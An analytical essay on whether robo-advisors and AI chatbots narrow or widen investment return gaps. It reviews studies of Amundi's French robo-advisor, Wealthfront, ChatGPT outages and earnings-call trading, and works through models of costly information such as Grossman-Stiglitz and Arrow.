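Many people don't use index funds at all. *Artificial Intelligence Alter Egos* (Ghysels, 2019) describes 22,972 Belgian brokerage customers between 2003 and 2012. They had access to exchange-traded funds, most of which track an index, but the median customer held only three stocks. An index fund would have diversified their holdings, but nobody was telling each of them to buy one. Robo-advisors partly solve this problem.

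### A robo-advisor in French savings plans

The most direct test of whether automated advice narrows return gaps comes from France. In August 2017, the asset manager Amundi introduced a robo-advisor in the savings plans it runs for employers. Companies pay part of their employees' compensation into these plans, and the employees divide the money among funds their employer has chosen. They had previously received no advice on how to do so. *Can Robot-Advising Reduce Inequalities?* (Bianchi and Brière, 2026) tracks their returns.

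The service asked employees about their attitude to risk, their financial knowledge and how long they planned to invest. It proposed a mix of funds from the employer's existing menu, so nobody gained access to a new investment. Two people with the same horizon and risk profile got the same recommendation whatever their wealth or gender. Those who accepted could change their mix whenever they liked, and the service emailed them if the mix drifted too far from the recommendation. Employees paid for the service themselves, through a fee that depended on the size of their account.

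By November 2018, Amundi had offered the service to 646,884 employees, of whom 14,635 had subscribed. Bianchi and Brière collected monthly records from January 2016 to June 2021 for all the subscribers and for a random 20,000 of the people who had started to sign up but then declined. They estimated the effect on returns with this equation:

r_it = a_i + b·T_it + c·(T_it × X_i) + m_t + e_it

Here r_it is the annual return, after fees, on account i in month t. T_it is 1 once the owner has subscribed and 0 before, and X_i is a characteristic such as the owner's wealth or earlier return. The term a_i captures whatever is constant about an account, m_t whatever happened to all accounts in the same month, and e_it is the unexplained remainder. The estimates of b and c show how much returns changed after subscription and how that change varied between people.

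Subscribers who had been earning low returns gained the most. An investor at the 25th percentile, with a return of 0.2 percent before the service existed, gained an estimated 5.95 percentage points a year. An investor at the 75th percentile, who had been earning 8.7 percent, gained an estimated 1.17 points. The gap between the two would shrink from 8.5 points to about 3.7.

Shareholdings also converged. At least a quarter of investors had previously held no shares. Subscribers in this group moved about 13.5 percent of their portfolio into shares, while those who already had 22.5 percent in shares added only 1.3 percentage points.

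The service also raised returns more for subscribers with less money in the plan. Those with €845 gained 3.45 points, while those with €16,800 gained 2.03, though subscribers with small balances may have had plenty of money elsewhere. Younger subscribers, aged about 36, gained 3.31 points, and older ones, aged about 54, gained 2.08. Men gained 2.86 points and women 1.97.

Bianchi and Brière then combined these gains with each group's probability of subscribing. By this calculation, the gap between richer and poorer investors fell by 37 percent, from 2.27 to 1.43 points, and the gap between older and younger investors fell by 74 percent. Women had been earning 0.04 points more than men. The service raised men's expected return by 0.48 points more than women's, which left men 0.43 points ahead.

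### How much the French service really equalized

The 37 percent figure depends on an artificially high rate of take-up. Bianchi and Brière used the probabilities of subscribing in their sample, 45 percent for poorer investors and 35 percent for richer ones. But the sample contained every subscriber and only a small fraction of those who declined the service. About 2.3 percent of all employees offered the service subscribed. The table shows how the gaps would change at different levels of take-up, using their estimates of each group's gains. The column for actual take-up assumes the groups differed in their readiness to subscribe as they did in the sample, and the last column assumes everyone would gain as much as the people who chose to subscribe.

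| Return gap, in percentage points a year | Before the service | Actual take-up (about 2.3%) | Take-up in the sample (35–45%) | Universal take-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer minus poorer | 2.27 | 2.22 | 1.43 | 0.85 |
| Older minus younger | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.19 | −0.49 |
| Men minus women | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.43 | 0.85 |

At the actual take-up rate, the service barely changed the gap between richer and poorer employees. With universal take-up, it would have closed almost two-thirds of that gap, but it would also have put younger investors ahead of older ones and men well ahead of women.

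The gains may also be overstated. The most dramatic result, the 5.95-point gain for people with low returns, may owe a lot to regression to the mean. Some people whose savings earned 0.2 percent in the months before August 2017 had been unlucky, and their returns would probably have recovered without advice. The equation has no term for such a recovery among people who didn't subscribe, so its estimate of the service's effect can include gains that would have happened anyway. Simple averages for the whole sample, more than half of whom never subscribed, show a similar pattern, with returns rising most for the investors who had the lowest returns before the launch and falling for those who had the highest.

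The gain that Bianchi and Brière attribute to rebalancing, meaning trades that restore the intended mix after prices have moved, is also hard to believe at its full size. To try to separate this effect from that of the initial change in portfolio, they compared subscribers with 1,295 people who had declined the service but already held nearly the recommended percentage in shares. They attribute 76 percent of the gain for low-return investors, or about 4.55 points a year, to rebalancing. But the average portfolio that the service proposed had only 25 percent in shares, so rebalancing would have had to add about 18 points a year to the return on the shares to add 4.55 points to the whole portfolio.

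Rebalancing probably helped somewhat. In *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, an earlier article on the same service, Bianchi and Brière found that subscribers stayed closer to their intended mix after receiving alerts. But the estimated gain from rebalancing is doubtful, and this matters for inequality because it accounts for the whole difference in gains between richer and poorer subscribers. The estimated gain from the initial change in portfolio was about 1.4 points for both groups.

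The comparisons by wealth, age and gender are less prone to regression to the mean, because the researchers did not group people by past returns. But the results still depend on the period studied. Share prices rose strongly between 2016 and 2021, apart from a sharp fall in early 2020, so almost anything that moved people into shares would have raised their returns. If prices had fallen, the same advice would have hurt poorer subscribers more, since they increased their shareholdings by 6.8 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6 for richer ones.

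The lasting effect can be roughly estimated without relying on those years. If shares beat safe investments by 5 points a year on average, holding an extra 6.8 percent of the portfolio in shares raises the expected return by 0.34 points, and an extra 2.6 percent raises it by 0.13. Even with universal take-up, the gap between richer and poorer investors would shrink by only about 0.2 points, which is less than a tenth of the original gap. Better rebalancing might add to this, but most of the reported narrowing would not last.

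The data come from Amundi, which sells the service and employs Brière. Both researchers state that they have no material interest in the results, and many of the weaknesses are visible only because they published the relevant numbers. Still, employees chose whether to subscribe rather than being assigned at random, and those who subscribed may have been about to give their savings more attention anyway.

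The French evidence is mixed on whether people avoid shares because they are unwilling or unable to take risks. Some employees who had held no shares bought them once software suggested it, so their earlier portfolios weren't a firm choice. But about 98 percent of those offered the service didn't subscribe. Some may have been content with what they had, and others may never have read the email.

### What American robo-advisors changed

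Until 2015, the US robo-advisor Wealthfront required clients to invest at least $5,000, which excluded people with less money. It then cut the minimum to $500. In *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, Reher and Sokolinski (2024) used this change to find out who the $5,000 minimum had kept out.

The new clients were mostly middle-class. The share of Wealthfront's investors from the second and third fifths of the American wealth distribution, who had roughly $1,000 to $42,000, rose from about 15 to 31 percent. Before Wealthfront cut its minimum, most new clients in this group invested exactly $5,000, which suggests that the minimum was holding them back. Afterwards, most invested less. New clients were half as wealthy as existing ones and earned $40,000 a year less, according to the Brandes Center's *Robo Advisors*, a summary of Reher's research. But the share from the poorest fifth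 of Americans, for whom even $500 was probably too much to risk, did not increase.

Reher and Sokolinski estimate that Wealthfront's portfolios had an expected return 2 percentage points a year higher than those similar investors built themselves. Much of the difference was compensation for taking more kinds of risk, such as the risks of holding bonds and of holding shares that are cheap relative to a company's assets. In a model of lifetime saving, access to the service was worth as much to new clients as a 0.8 percent increase in their spending for the rest of their lives. That benefit is modest for 2 extra points of return, presumably because people with a few thousand dollars will pay for most of their lifetime spending out of wages.

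In the same model, removing the improvement in diversification cut the benefit by 70 percent. Extra exposure to the stock market hardly mattered, because most of these people already owned shares. French subscribers, by contrast, often held none, and moving into shares was a large part of what changed for them. The benefit of automated advice therefore depends on what its clients were doing wrong. Both groups had chosen to look into the service, so neither represents the general population.

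Other studies agree that people with poorly diversified portfolios benefit most. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) found that previously undiversified investors bought more stocks after adopting a robo-advisor, and that their portfolios then fluctuated less and earned more. Already well-diversified investors ended up holding fewer stocks. But the people who adopted the service had more money invested than those who didn't, and traded more. In France, by contrast, poorer investors were more likely than richer ones to subscribe, so whether automated advice reaches the people who need it most varies.

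Rossi and Utkus (2024), in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, studied people who had managed their own money before joining a large American robo-advisor. The service moved them into index funds, lowered their fees and reduced their preference for American shares over foreign ones. It also raised their Sharpe ratio, the return above the safe rate divided by how much that return fluctuates. An earlier version of the study, *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (2020), attributes the better risk-adjusted performance mainly to lower risk. A client can therefore be much better off without earning a higher return, so comparing returns alone would miss most of the benefit. Someone who already owned a cheap world index fund would have had little to gain from these changes.

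All of this assumes that the automated advice is sound. Ghysels and his colleagues simulated how several kinds of robo-advisor would have invested the Belgian investors' money. Simple rules, such as dividing the money equally among the available assets, were of little value to anyone. A version that used machine learning to predict returns and risks performed much better, especially for low-income and risk-averse people. Part of its success came from moving into cash during the 2008 financial crisis. That was good advice for a few thousand investors, but not everyone could have followed it, because every share sold needs a buyer.

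### Why good advice gives people different returns

Even an ideal advisor would recommend different amounts of risk to different people, partly because their future wages differ. Imagine a 25-year-old with $20,000 in savings and a secure job that will pay her another $980,000, in today's money, over her career. A retiree has $500,000 in savings and no other income. Both are comfortable holding 40 percent of their total wealth, including future wages, in shares. For the worker, that would be $400,000, far more than her savings, so she should put all $20,000 into shares. The retiree should put in $200,000. If safe investments return 2 percent and shares are expected to return 7 percent, the worker can expect 7 percent on her savings and the retiree 4 percent, although they have the same advisor and the same attitude to risk.

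The example depends on the worker's wages being safe. If she sells luxury apartments on commission, her income will probably fall when the stock market does, and she should hold fewer shares.

Wealthfront also adjusts portfolios for wealth, putting a larger proportion of richer clients' money into shares than it does for poorer clients of the same age. Considering only future wages would lead to the opposite recommendation, because wages are a smaller part of what a rich person owns. Presumably the service gives more weight to poorer clients being less able to absorb a loss. Reher and Sokolinski estimate that adjusting portfolios for wealth benefits clients about as much as adjusting them for age. If they are right, good advice creates some of the return gap between rich and poor, and removing that part of the gap would make many poorer clients worse off.

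The French service did the same on a smaller scale. It recommended that investors with €16,800 in the plan hold about 5 percentage points more in shares than those with €845. It did not use their wealth in its calculations, but the richer investors reported longer horizons and scored higher on the measure of risk tolerance and financial knowledge. At a 5-point premium for shares, the larger holding adds just under 0.3 percentage points to expected annual return.

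The service also recommended about 6 points less in shares to women than to men, and it is less clear that this advice was suitable. Before the service existed, women in the plans held about as much in shares as men. They scored lower on the questionnaire, but Bianchi and Brière note that women tend to be less confident about financial questions, which may affect how they rate their own capacity for risk. Women were also less likely than men to subscribe, and the difference was about twice as large when the service proposed buying more shares. If the scores reflect a real dislike of risk, the new gap between men and women results from respecting what women want. If they reflect a lack of confidence, the service led some women to accept lower returns than they would have chosen with better information, and better questions could close part of the gap.

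## Why prices cannot reflect everything if information costs money

An index fund buys every share at whatever price the market has set, so its investors rely on other people to work out what companies are worth. Those people spend money on research, and they will stop if it doesn't pay. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), the economists Grossman and Stiglitz showed that share prices therefore can't reflect everything that research could reveal. If they did, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it, and prices would soon reflect very little. The first person to do some research could then make a lot of money, so that situation couldn't last either. Prices have to settle somewhere in between.

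If that is right, some investors will know more than prices reflect as long as information costs money, and they will earn higher returns than everyone else. The size of their advantage depends on that cost, which AI is reducing.

### How part of a signal gets into the price

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, people divide their money between a safe asset and a share. At the end of the period the share pays

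payoff = signal + surprise

Any investor who pays a cost c sees the signal in advance, but nobody can foresee the surprise. The signal might be what a careful analyst could learn about a company's sales, and the surprise might be a lawsuit next spring. Investors all have the same risk aversion, a, and differ only in whether they have paid for the signal.

An informed investor (one who has paid) compares the signal with the price. Ignoring interest, she buys

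(signal − price) / (a × Var(payoff | signal))

shares, where Var(payoff | signal) is the variance of the payoff for someone who already knows the signal. She buys more when the share looks cheap and less when she is unsure or dislikes risk. An uninformed investor uses the same formula, but has to guess the payoff from the price. Experience has taught him how prices and payoffs go together, so he knows that a high price probably means somebody has good news.

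He can't be certain, because prices also move for other reasons. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the share's value, such as needing cash for a house. Grossman and Stiglitz represent them as random changes in the number of shares on the market. The price may be high because informed investors are buying, or because few people happened to need cash that week. What the uninformed investor can extract from the price is

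signal − (a × Var(payoff | signal) / λ) × (supply − average supply)

where λ is the fraction of investors who are informed. As λ rises, the noise matters less and the price gives away more of the signal, so there is less reason to pay for it. People keep switching between the two groups until both are equally well off, which happens when

Var(payoff | price) / Var(payoff | signal) = e^(2ac)

The left side measures how much more uncertainty the uninformed investor faces than the informed one. The right side depends only on the cost of the signal and people's dislike of risk.

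Suppose each investor has $100,000 and a is 0.00002 per dollar, so she would pay about $1,000 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $10,000. If the signal costs $5,000, ac is 0.1 and the ratio is e^0.2, or 1.22. If AI cuts the cost to $500, ac is 0.01 and the ratio is 1.02. Suppose also that a share's payoff has a standard deviation of $10 for an investor who knows the signal. For an investor who sees only the price, the standard deviation is $11.05 when the signal costs $5,000 and $10.10 when it costs $500.

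The table adds two assumptions to this example: the signal accounts for half of the variance in the payoff, and a fifth of investors buy it at $5,000.

| Cost of the signal | Ratio of variances | Share of the signal's variance that the price reveals | Investors who buy the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1.22 | 78% | 20% |
| $500 | 1.02 | 98% | 74% |
| $280 | 1.01 | 99% | 100% |

As long as some investors remain uninformed, cheaper AI shrinks the informed investors' advantage but can't remove it. If the signal costs less than about $280, everyone buys it and the formula no longer applies. All investors then know the same thing and, because the model treats them as alike in every other way, can expect the same return, even if the signal isn't free. This result depends on the assumptions that there is only one signal to buy and that everyone has the same reasons to buy it.

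AI may also make signals more accurate. A more accurate signal always makes the price more informative, but it can either raise or lower the number of investors who pay for it. As the signal approaches perfection, the share of investors who buy it falls toward zero, because those who have it trade on it so heavily that the price reveals it to everyone else.

### Equal welfare, unequal returns

It is easy to misread the model as saying that informed and uninformed investors earn the same return once the cost of information is subtracted. What the model equalizes is their welfare. Working through the formulas, an informed investor's expected profit exceeds an uninformed investor's by at least

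(e^(2ac) − 1) / a

When the signal costs $500, an investor with $100,000 who buys it has an expected profit about $1,010 higher before the cost, or 1 percent of her money, and about $510 higher after it. She is no better off, because the $510 only compensates her for the extra risk of the larger positions she takes when she acts on the signal. When the signal costs $5,000, her expected profit is at least $11,070 higher before the cost and $6,070 higher after it.

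The uninformed investors would gain nothing by copying the informed ones. A researcher who looked at their accounts would still find a lasting gap in returns, and might wrongly conclude that the uninformed investors needed better advice.

### What AI does to the cost of information

Prices can also miss public information if nobody has time to read it all. In *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026) treated each of twelve versions of OpenAI's models from 2021 to 2025 as a summary of what people had written up to the date its training data ended. They used each version to score the outlook for about 7,000 American companies. Companies with higher scores tended to earn higher returns over the following month, and analysts tended to raise their forecasts for them, even after the researchers allowed for how expensive the shares already were. So the prices did not reflect everything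 in the public record.

The scores predicted returns better for companies that many analysts follow than for more obscure ones, which suggests that the obstacle was the cost of combining many documents rather than a lack of attention. Language models reduce this kind of cost, so the advantage should shrink as more investors use them. Similarly, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, report that ChatGPT's judgments of whether a news headline was good news predicted the next day's returns, but the profits from trading on those judgments fell as such models became more common.

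Some of the cost may be much harder to reduce. *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (Simonian, 2026), a report for the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, argues that AI makes patterns in market data cheap to find but leaves them expensive to check. Suppose an investor tests 10,000 patterns, of which 100 are real. At the usual 5 percent level of significance, about 495 of the 9,900 worthless patterns will look real by chance. If the tests also catch 80 of the real ones, only about one in seven of the apparent discoveries is real.

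More computing power can't produce another fifty years of market history to test patterns on. The usual solution is to wait and see which patterns keep working, but Simonian points out that developers may have replaced the model by then, so the test would no longer apply to the one in use. Investors can limit this problem by keeping old versions of the model, as Lehner and Lopez-Lira did, but they still have to wait. In the meantime, anyone who has checked more carefully can profit from investors who trade on false patterns.

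### Why information is worth more to the rich

For a given level of risk aversion, a, an investor in Grossman and Stiglitz's model buys the same number of shares however rich they are. This simplifies the mathematics, but in reality richer people usually invest more in shares, and a fact about a company is worth more to someone who can invest more money based on it.

For investors who follow the Kelly rule, *The Logarithmic Investor's Decision to Acquire Costly Information* shows that the amount worth paying for information is proportional to wealth. If a report is worth 0.5 percent of a person's wealth, it is worth up to $50,000 to someone with $10 million and up to $500 to someone with $100,000. At a price of $500, it isn't worth buying for anyone with less than $100,000.

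Arrow (1986), in *The Demand for Information and the Distribution of Income*, asked how this affects inequality. In Arrow's model, people can buy a more accurate forecast before betting on an uncertain outcome. Each unit of accuracy costs the same however much they invest, so richer people buy more of it. People below a certain wealth buy none. Well above that threshold, the expected payoff per dollar invested grows roughly with the square root of wealth, so someone with 100 times as much to invest can expect roughly 10 times the payoff per dollar.

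Arrow didn't believe that number. It might be too high because rich people's time is worth more, which makes their research more expensive, and because research can remove only part of the uncertainty. The model also has very rich people spending almost a third of their money on information, which nobody does. But the direction of the effect is plausible.

In Arrow's model, cheaper information helps richer investors more than poorer ones. Suppose one investor has $10,000, another has $1 million, and information is at first worth buying only for people with more than $100,000. By Arrow's formulas, the richer investor's expected payoff per dollar is then 1.9 times the poorer one's. If information becomes 100 times cheaper, the threshold falls to $1,000 and both investors buy some. Both do better, but the richer investor's expected payoff per dollar is now 9.3 times the poorer one's, because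 she buys far more accuracy.

That result depends on investors always being able to buy more accuracy. If research can reveal only so much about a company, as Arrow suggested, rich investors will reach that limit first and cheaper information will then let others catch up. Much of the disagreement about AI advisors is about which of these cases applies. An ordinary person choosing between index funds can probably reach the limit already, but the limit may be far off for predicting next month's share prices, where it matters how much accuracy additional computing power and private data can buy.

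Joel Peress added a stock market to this kind of model in a 2004 paper, *Wealth, Information Acquisition and Portfolio Choice*. In Arrow's version, one person's information doesn't affect the prices others pay. In Peress's it does, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's, but noise keeps prices from revealing all the information, and richer investors still buy more of it. In *Erratum* (2011), Peress corrected an error in the model by assuming that investors learn about a share's average payoff rather than the payoff itself. The correction did not change the conclusions.

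Lei (2019), in *Information and Inequality*, tried to measure how much cheaper information affects wealth inequality. In Lei's model, everyone starts with the same wealth and invests in a private project. Some get lucky, use the money to learn more about their project, become more confident in it and invest a larger share of their wealth. Judging by hedge fund fees, Lei estimates that information became 11 times cheaper for the median American household between 1981 and 2014. In the model, this raises the share of wealth held by the richest 1 percent from 24.4 to 32.7 percent. The actual share rose to 37.2 percent, so cheaper information could account for about two-thirds of the increase.

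This is probably an upper bound. Hedge fund fees are an indirect measure of what information costs. In the model, rich people take more risk because they are better informed, but they may simply be able to afford larger losses. Lei also assumes that information about one person's project is useless to anyone else, so the result applies better to family businesses than to shares in Apple. Lei acknowledges that cheaper information would presumably reduce inequality in models where some investors profit from others' ignorance.

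*Investment in Financial Information and Portfolio Performance* reports that customers of a large Italian bank who invested more in financial information earned higher returns on their financial wealth. The article also notes that people who overrate their information can earn higher average returns but end up with badly balanced portfolios, so the higher returns don't prove that the information was worth what they paid.

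Small investors could also share the cost of research. If a million people with $10,000 each use the same AI advisor, it can research a company once and spread Arrow's fixed cost over $10 billion, which makes each person's share trivial. Mutual funds have long spread costs in the same way. But the profit is harder to share, because when a million clients all try to buy an underpriced stock, they push up its price and most of them gain little or nothing. *Information Acquisition and Portfolio Under-Diversification* describes the general pattern that an asset's expected return falls as investors learn more about it. In that model, investors who start out identical do best by specializing in different information, so they end up with different portfolios and realized returns.

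### Who loses to informed investors

If an informed investor buys a share for less than it is worth, someone else has sold it for too little. It isn't obvious who would do that if everyone had a good advisor. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that under certain conditions nobody would make such a sale.

Their paper includes an example that works as follows. Ana and Ben are thinking of betting $1 on a share. Ana wins if it rises and Ben wins if it falls. The company is in one of five situations, and both of them know these probabilities:

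| Situation | Chance that this is the situation and the share rises | Chance that this is the situation and the share falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Each has done some research. Ana can learn from hers that the situation is 1 or 2, that it is 3 or 4, or that it is 5. Ben can learn from his that it is 1, that it is 2 or 3, or that it is 4 or 5. The true situation is 3, so Ana knows only that it is 3 or 4, which gives the share a two-thirds chance of rising. Ben knows only that it is 2 or 3, which gives the share a two-thirds chance of falling, so they both want to bet.

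But Ana should wonder why Ben is willing. If the situation were 5, she would know it and refuse to bet, since the share would probably fall. So if Ben knew from his research that it was 4 or 5 and saw that Ana was willing, he could conclude that it was 4 and would refuse, because he would probably lose. Ana can therefore infer from Ben's willingness that the situation is 3, not 4. In 3 the share is as likely to fall as to rise, so she should turn down the bet if she dislikes risk at all.

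Milgrom and Stokey proved that the same thing happens in general. Suppose people have already made every trade that benefits both sides for other reasons, such as spreading risk, and agree about what any new evidence would mean. Suppose also that they are all rational and risk-averse, know this about each other, know that the others know it, and so on. Then new private information never leads them to trade, because any offer to trade on it reveals it, and the price moves before anyone can profit.

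*More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, points out that if private information earns nothing, no one has a reason to look for it. The post regards this as a good reason to reject the theory's assumptions, since people plainly do profit from private information. That seems right for today's markets. But the Milgrom-Stokey theorem still helps in thinking about universal AI advice because it identifies who could lose to informed investors, namely people who trade for reasons other than profit and people who misjudge what others know.

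Good advice would reduce the number in both groups. An advisor could warn a client that the seller of a hot share may know more about it than she does, and could persuade her to keep an emergency fund so that she rarely has to sell in a hurry. But people will still retire, divorce and buy houses, and some of them will always need to sell at a bad moment. Poorer people may need to do so more often because they have less to fall back on.

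*On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (Breugem, 2026) suggests that informed investors might not need noise traders. Its model drops the assumption that wealth has no effect on how many dollars people will risk. In one simple case, the price then equals the average of investors' probability estimates. Suppose a security pays $1 if a new drug works, and everyone initially puts the chance at 50 percent. Three equally rich investors then get independent evidence and revise their estimates to 90, 10 and 90 percent. Together their evidence implies a 90 percent chance, because the pessimist's evidence cancels out that of one optimist. The price is 63 cents. But it would also be 63 cents if all three had put the chance at 63 percent, and their combined evidence would then imply 84 percent. Someone who sees only the price can't distinguish between the two cases.

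This example assumes that the three investors ignore the information in the price. Breugem's simulations suggest that even when investors learn from prices, prices still hide some information, and that people keep trading and can profit from research. If so, the paradox can be resolved without noise traders. This is hard to accept because Milgrom and Stokey's proof covers all risk-averse investors, including Breugem's. These investors trade only when they expect a profit. If all of them read prices correctly, everyone who trades must profit on average, which is impossible when each gain is somebody else's loss. Some of the simulated investors must therefore be misreading prices, and they take the place of the noise traders. Breugem's model also has an equilibrium in which prices reveal everything and nobody trades.

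### How well AI agents read prices

Whether AI advisors could save their clients from such losses depends partly on how well they can infer what other people know. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested this by having language models trade. In each market, three AI agents received private clues about a yes-or-no question and traded a security that paid 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. No agent could be sure of the answer from its own clues, but all the clues together were enough to determine it. In theory, fully rational traders would have driven the price to the correct value every time.

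Galanis ran 1,772 markets at four levels of difficulty in January 2026. In the median market, the final price implied a probability of 0.91 for the correct answer. The figure was almost 1 at the two easiest levels, 0.73 at the third, and 0.5, no better than a coin toss, at the hardest. The hardest puzzle required the models to reason about what others knew about what others knew. They seemed to manage about two steps of this, roughly as many as people do in similar experiments. Telling the models what had affected accuracy and profits in earlier markets didn't help.

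In April, Galanis tried three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found the right answer more often at the three easier levels. At the hardest level they didn't, but the price ended near the wrong answer less often and near 0.5 more often. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better at the hardest level.

More capable agents made more money, but an agent's profits fell as the average capability of its group rose. This supports the equal-returns claim as far as trading skill is concerned, because an advantage over other traders disappears when everyone has it. But the agents' profits did not come only from one another, because they traded with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell. Such a program generally loses money when traders push the price toward the true value, so whoever runs it is in effect paying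 for the information. Real stock markets have no such sponsor, so the people who trade at bad prices cover the cost.

### Why index investors need other people's research

Buying an index fund, as standard advice recommends, avoids most of these losses because someone who rarely trades gives informed investors few chances to profit at her expense. But not everyone could follow this advice, because passive funds depend on active investors to find the right prices. Athenarium's *Information, efficiency, and impossibility* credits this point about passive funds to the investor Howard Marks. If all the money were in index funds, a company whose sales had collapsed would keep attracting the same share of people's savings as before.

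Buying index funds can still be good advice for any one person. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, people who do no research are exactly as well off as those who do, because research becomes more profitable whenever too few people do it. If AI advisors moved so many people into index funds that prices became unreliable, checking companies' accounts would become more profitable, and some investors would go back to it.

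The number who do so could be quite small. Suppose universal advice halved the amount of noise trading (measured by its standard deviation) but left the cost of research unchanged. In the model, the share of informed investors would also halve, from 20 to 10 percent in the earlier example. Prices would stay exactly as informative as before, because the loss of researchers would offset the reduction in noise. Each remaining researcher would have as large an advantage as before, so total profits from private information would also fall by about half.

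If wealth matters as Arrow and Peress think it does, the people who kept doing research would mostly be large investors and the funds that serve them. They would earn higher returns than index investors before costs, and the largest would do so after costs too. Their advantage would depend on how much other people still lost by trading at the wrong time or price, so advice that prevented those trades would reduce it.

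## Who gains when investors use chatbots

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with a phone has been able to get a summary of a company's accounts in seconds. This could narrow or widen the gap between amateur and professional investors, depending on how much extra benefit skilled users get from the same tool. Researchers have found some evidence of both.

### How investors use chatbots

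More than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about personal finance, according to OpenAI figures that Zheng (2026) cites in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 1,000 American adults for *AI Financial Advice* and found that 48 percent had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the previous three months. About half of those users had asked about investing. Far fewer people seem to use AI regularly to manage their investments. YouGov found that only 14 percent of American investors without a financial advisor say they use AI tools.

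An earlier paper, *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024), surveyed 2,175 retail investors, meaning people who invest their own money. Of these, 47 percent had used generative AI to process financial information or inform a decision, though 41 percent of those users did so only rarely. They mostly used it to interpret financial data and look up financial terms. The paper also sorted more than 40,000 questions that customers of the brokerage app Public had asked its chatbot. Customers most often wanted something explained, such as whether a company's profit margins were healthy.

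The two surveys asked different people different questions, so their figures of 47 and 48 percent don't show that use has stayed the same since 2024. Both probably overstate use in the general population. Choukhmane and colleagues recruited their respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Blankespoor and colleagues recruited about half of theirs the same way, and the other half were customers of Public, which promotes its own chatbot.

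Some investors were already getting more out of chatbots than others in 2024. Those with more financial education were more likely to use them for complex tasks, such as comparing companies, and to process earnings reports and analysts' research. About a quarter of people who had never used AI for investing said they were unlikely to start.

Brokers are making it easier to act on a chatbot's suggestions. In August 2026, Scalable Capital became the first bank in Europe to let customers connect their investment accounts to outside AI assistants, according to PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants*. The American broker Robinhood restricts the AI to a separate account, and Interactive Brokers allows it only to advise. Because many people already use chatbots, these connections could raise take-up of AI advice well above the roughly 2 percent take-up of Amundi's robo-advisor in France.

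### What happens when ChatGPT fails

Several teams of researchers have studied how chatbots affect investors by looking at trading during ChatGPT outages. They did not simply compare the returns of users and non-users, because the two groups differ in too many other ways for the comparison to reveal much. When ChatGPT fails without warning during a trading day, all its users lose it at once, for reasons unrelated to the stock market. If trading then differs from what is normal for that time of day, investors were probably using ChatGPT to trade.

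*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) applied this method to the American stock market. It identified eight major ChatGPT outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting about two hours on average. Trading volume fell by roughly 10 percent of its average level, according to Chong's article about the research, *Generative AI and the stock market*. The drop began about half an hour after ChatGPT failed, so investors were probably using it to analyze information rather than to place orders.

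A 10 percent fall is surprisingly large for a product that had been public for less than a year, and with only eight outages, a few quiet afternoons could have exaggerated it. But the pattern across companies is harder to attribute to chance. Trading fell more in companies that had just released news, when investors have the most to read, and in companies whose shares were largely held by institutions that trade frequently. Chong reports that the decline was larger among institutional investors than among retail investors. Retail investors were using ChatGPT too. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) estimates that their trading volume falls by 5.6 percent during outages.

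Cheng and colleagues also found that each trade moved prices less during ChatGPT outages. Trades usually move prices more when others in the market suspect that the buyer or seller knows something they don't. The smaller effect suggests that some of the people who stopped trading during outages had been better informed than those they traded with, and that ChatGPT helped give them that advantage. Over longer periods, use of ChatGPT seems to have made share prices more informative, which helps anyone who buys at the market price, including index fund investors.

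ChatGPT outages are a weaker test of how chatbots affect the market now that investors can switch to a rival. Lu, Xu and Vulicevic (March 2026) therefore cover failures of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March 2023 and November 2025, and separate out those that hit more than one provider, according to LeCompte, in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*. They focus on outages that coincide with company news and last beyond the close of trading, and compare each company's stock return with those of similar companies. If prices respond to news more slowly when chatbots are down, chatbots must normally speed up the response. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* reports such a slowdown during ChatGPT outages. Faster responses leave less profit for whoever reads the news first, but they also give retail investors less time to act on what a chatbot tells them.

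### Amateurs who trade like short sellers

The best evidence that chatbots narrow the gap comes from earnings calls, in which executives discuss their company's results with analysts. A transcript averages about 7,000 words, and investors have to digest many in a few weeks each quarter. The accounting professor Xiumin Martin and three colleagues had ChatGPT rate how positive each call was, and checked whether investors bought after calls that it rated highly and sold after calls that it rated poorly. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes the results.

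Martin's team compared retail investors with short sellers, mostly professionals, who borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply. The short sellers' trades already matched ChatGPT's ratings years before its release, presumably because they used older and more expensive software to read the transcripts. Retail investors' trades began to match the ratings almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, and the match nearly disappeared during outages. This makes it unlikely that retail investors had become better at reading transcripts themselves, or that some other change in late 2022 was responsible.

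Another study found signs that professionals' advantage had shrunk. It compared companies by how much scope their disclosures gave AI to help investors. Where that scope was greatest, informed trading and trading costs both fell after ChatGPT's release, according to the University at Buffalo's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift*. Retail investors also became more likely to trade in the same direction.

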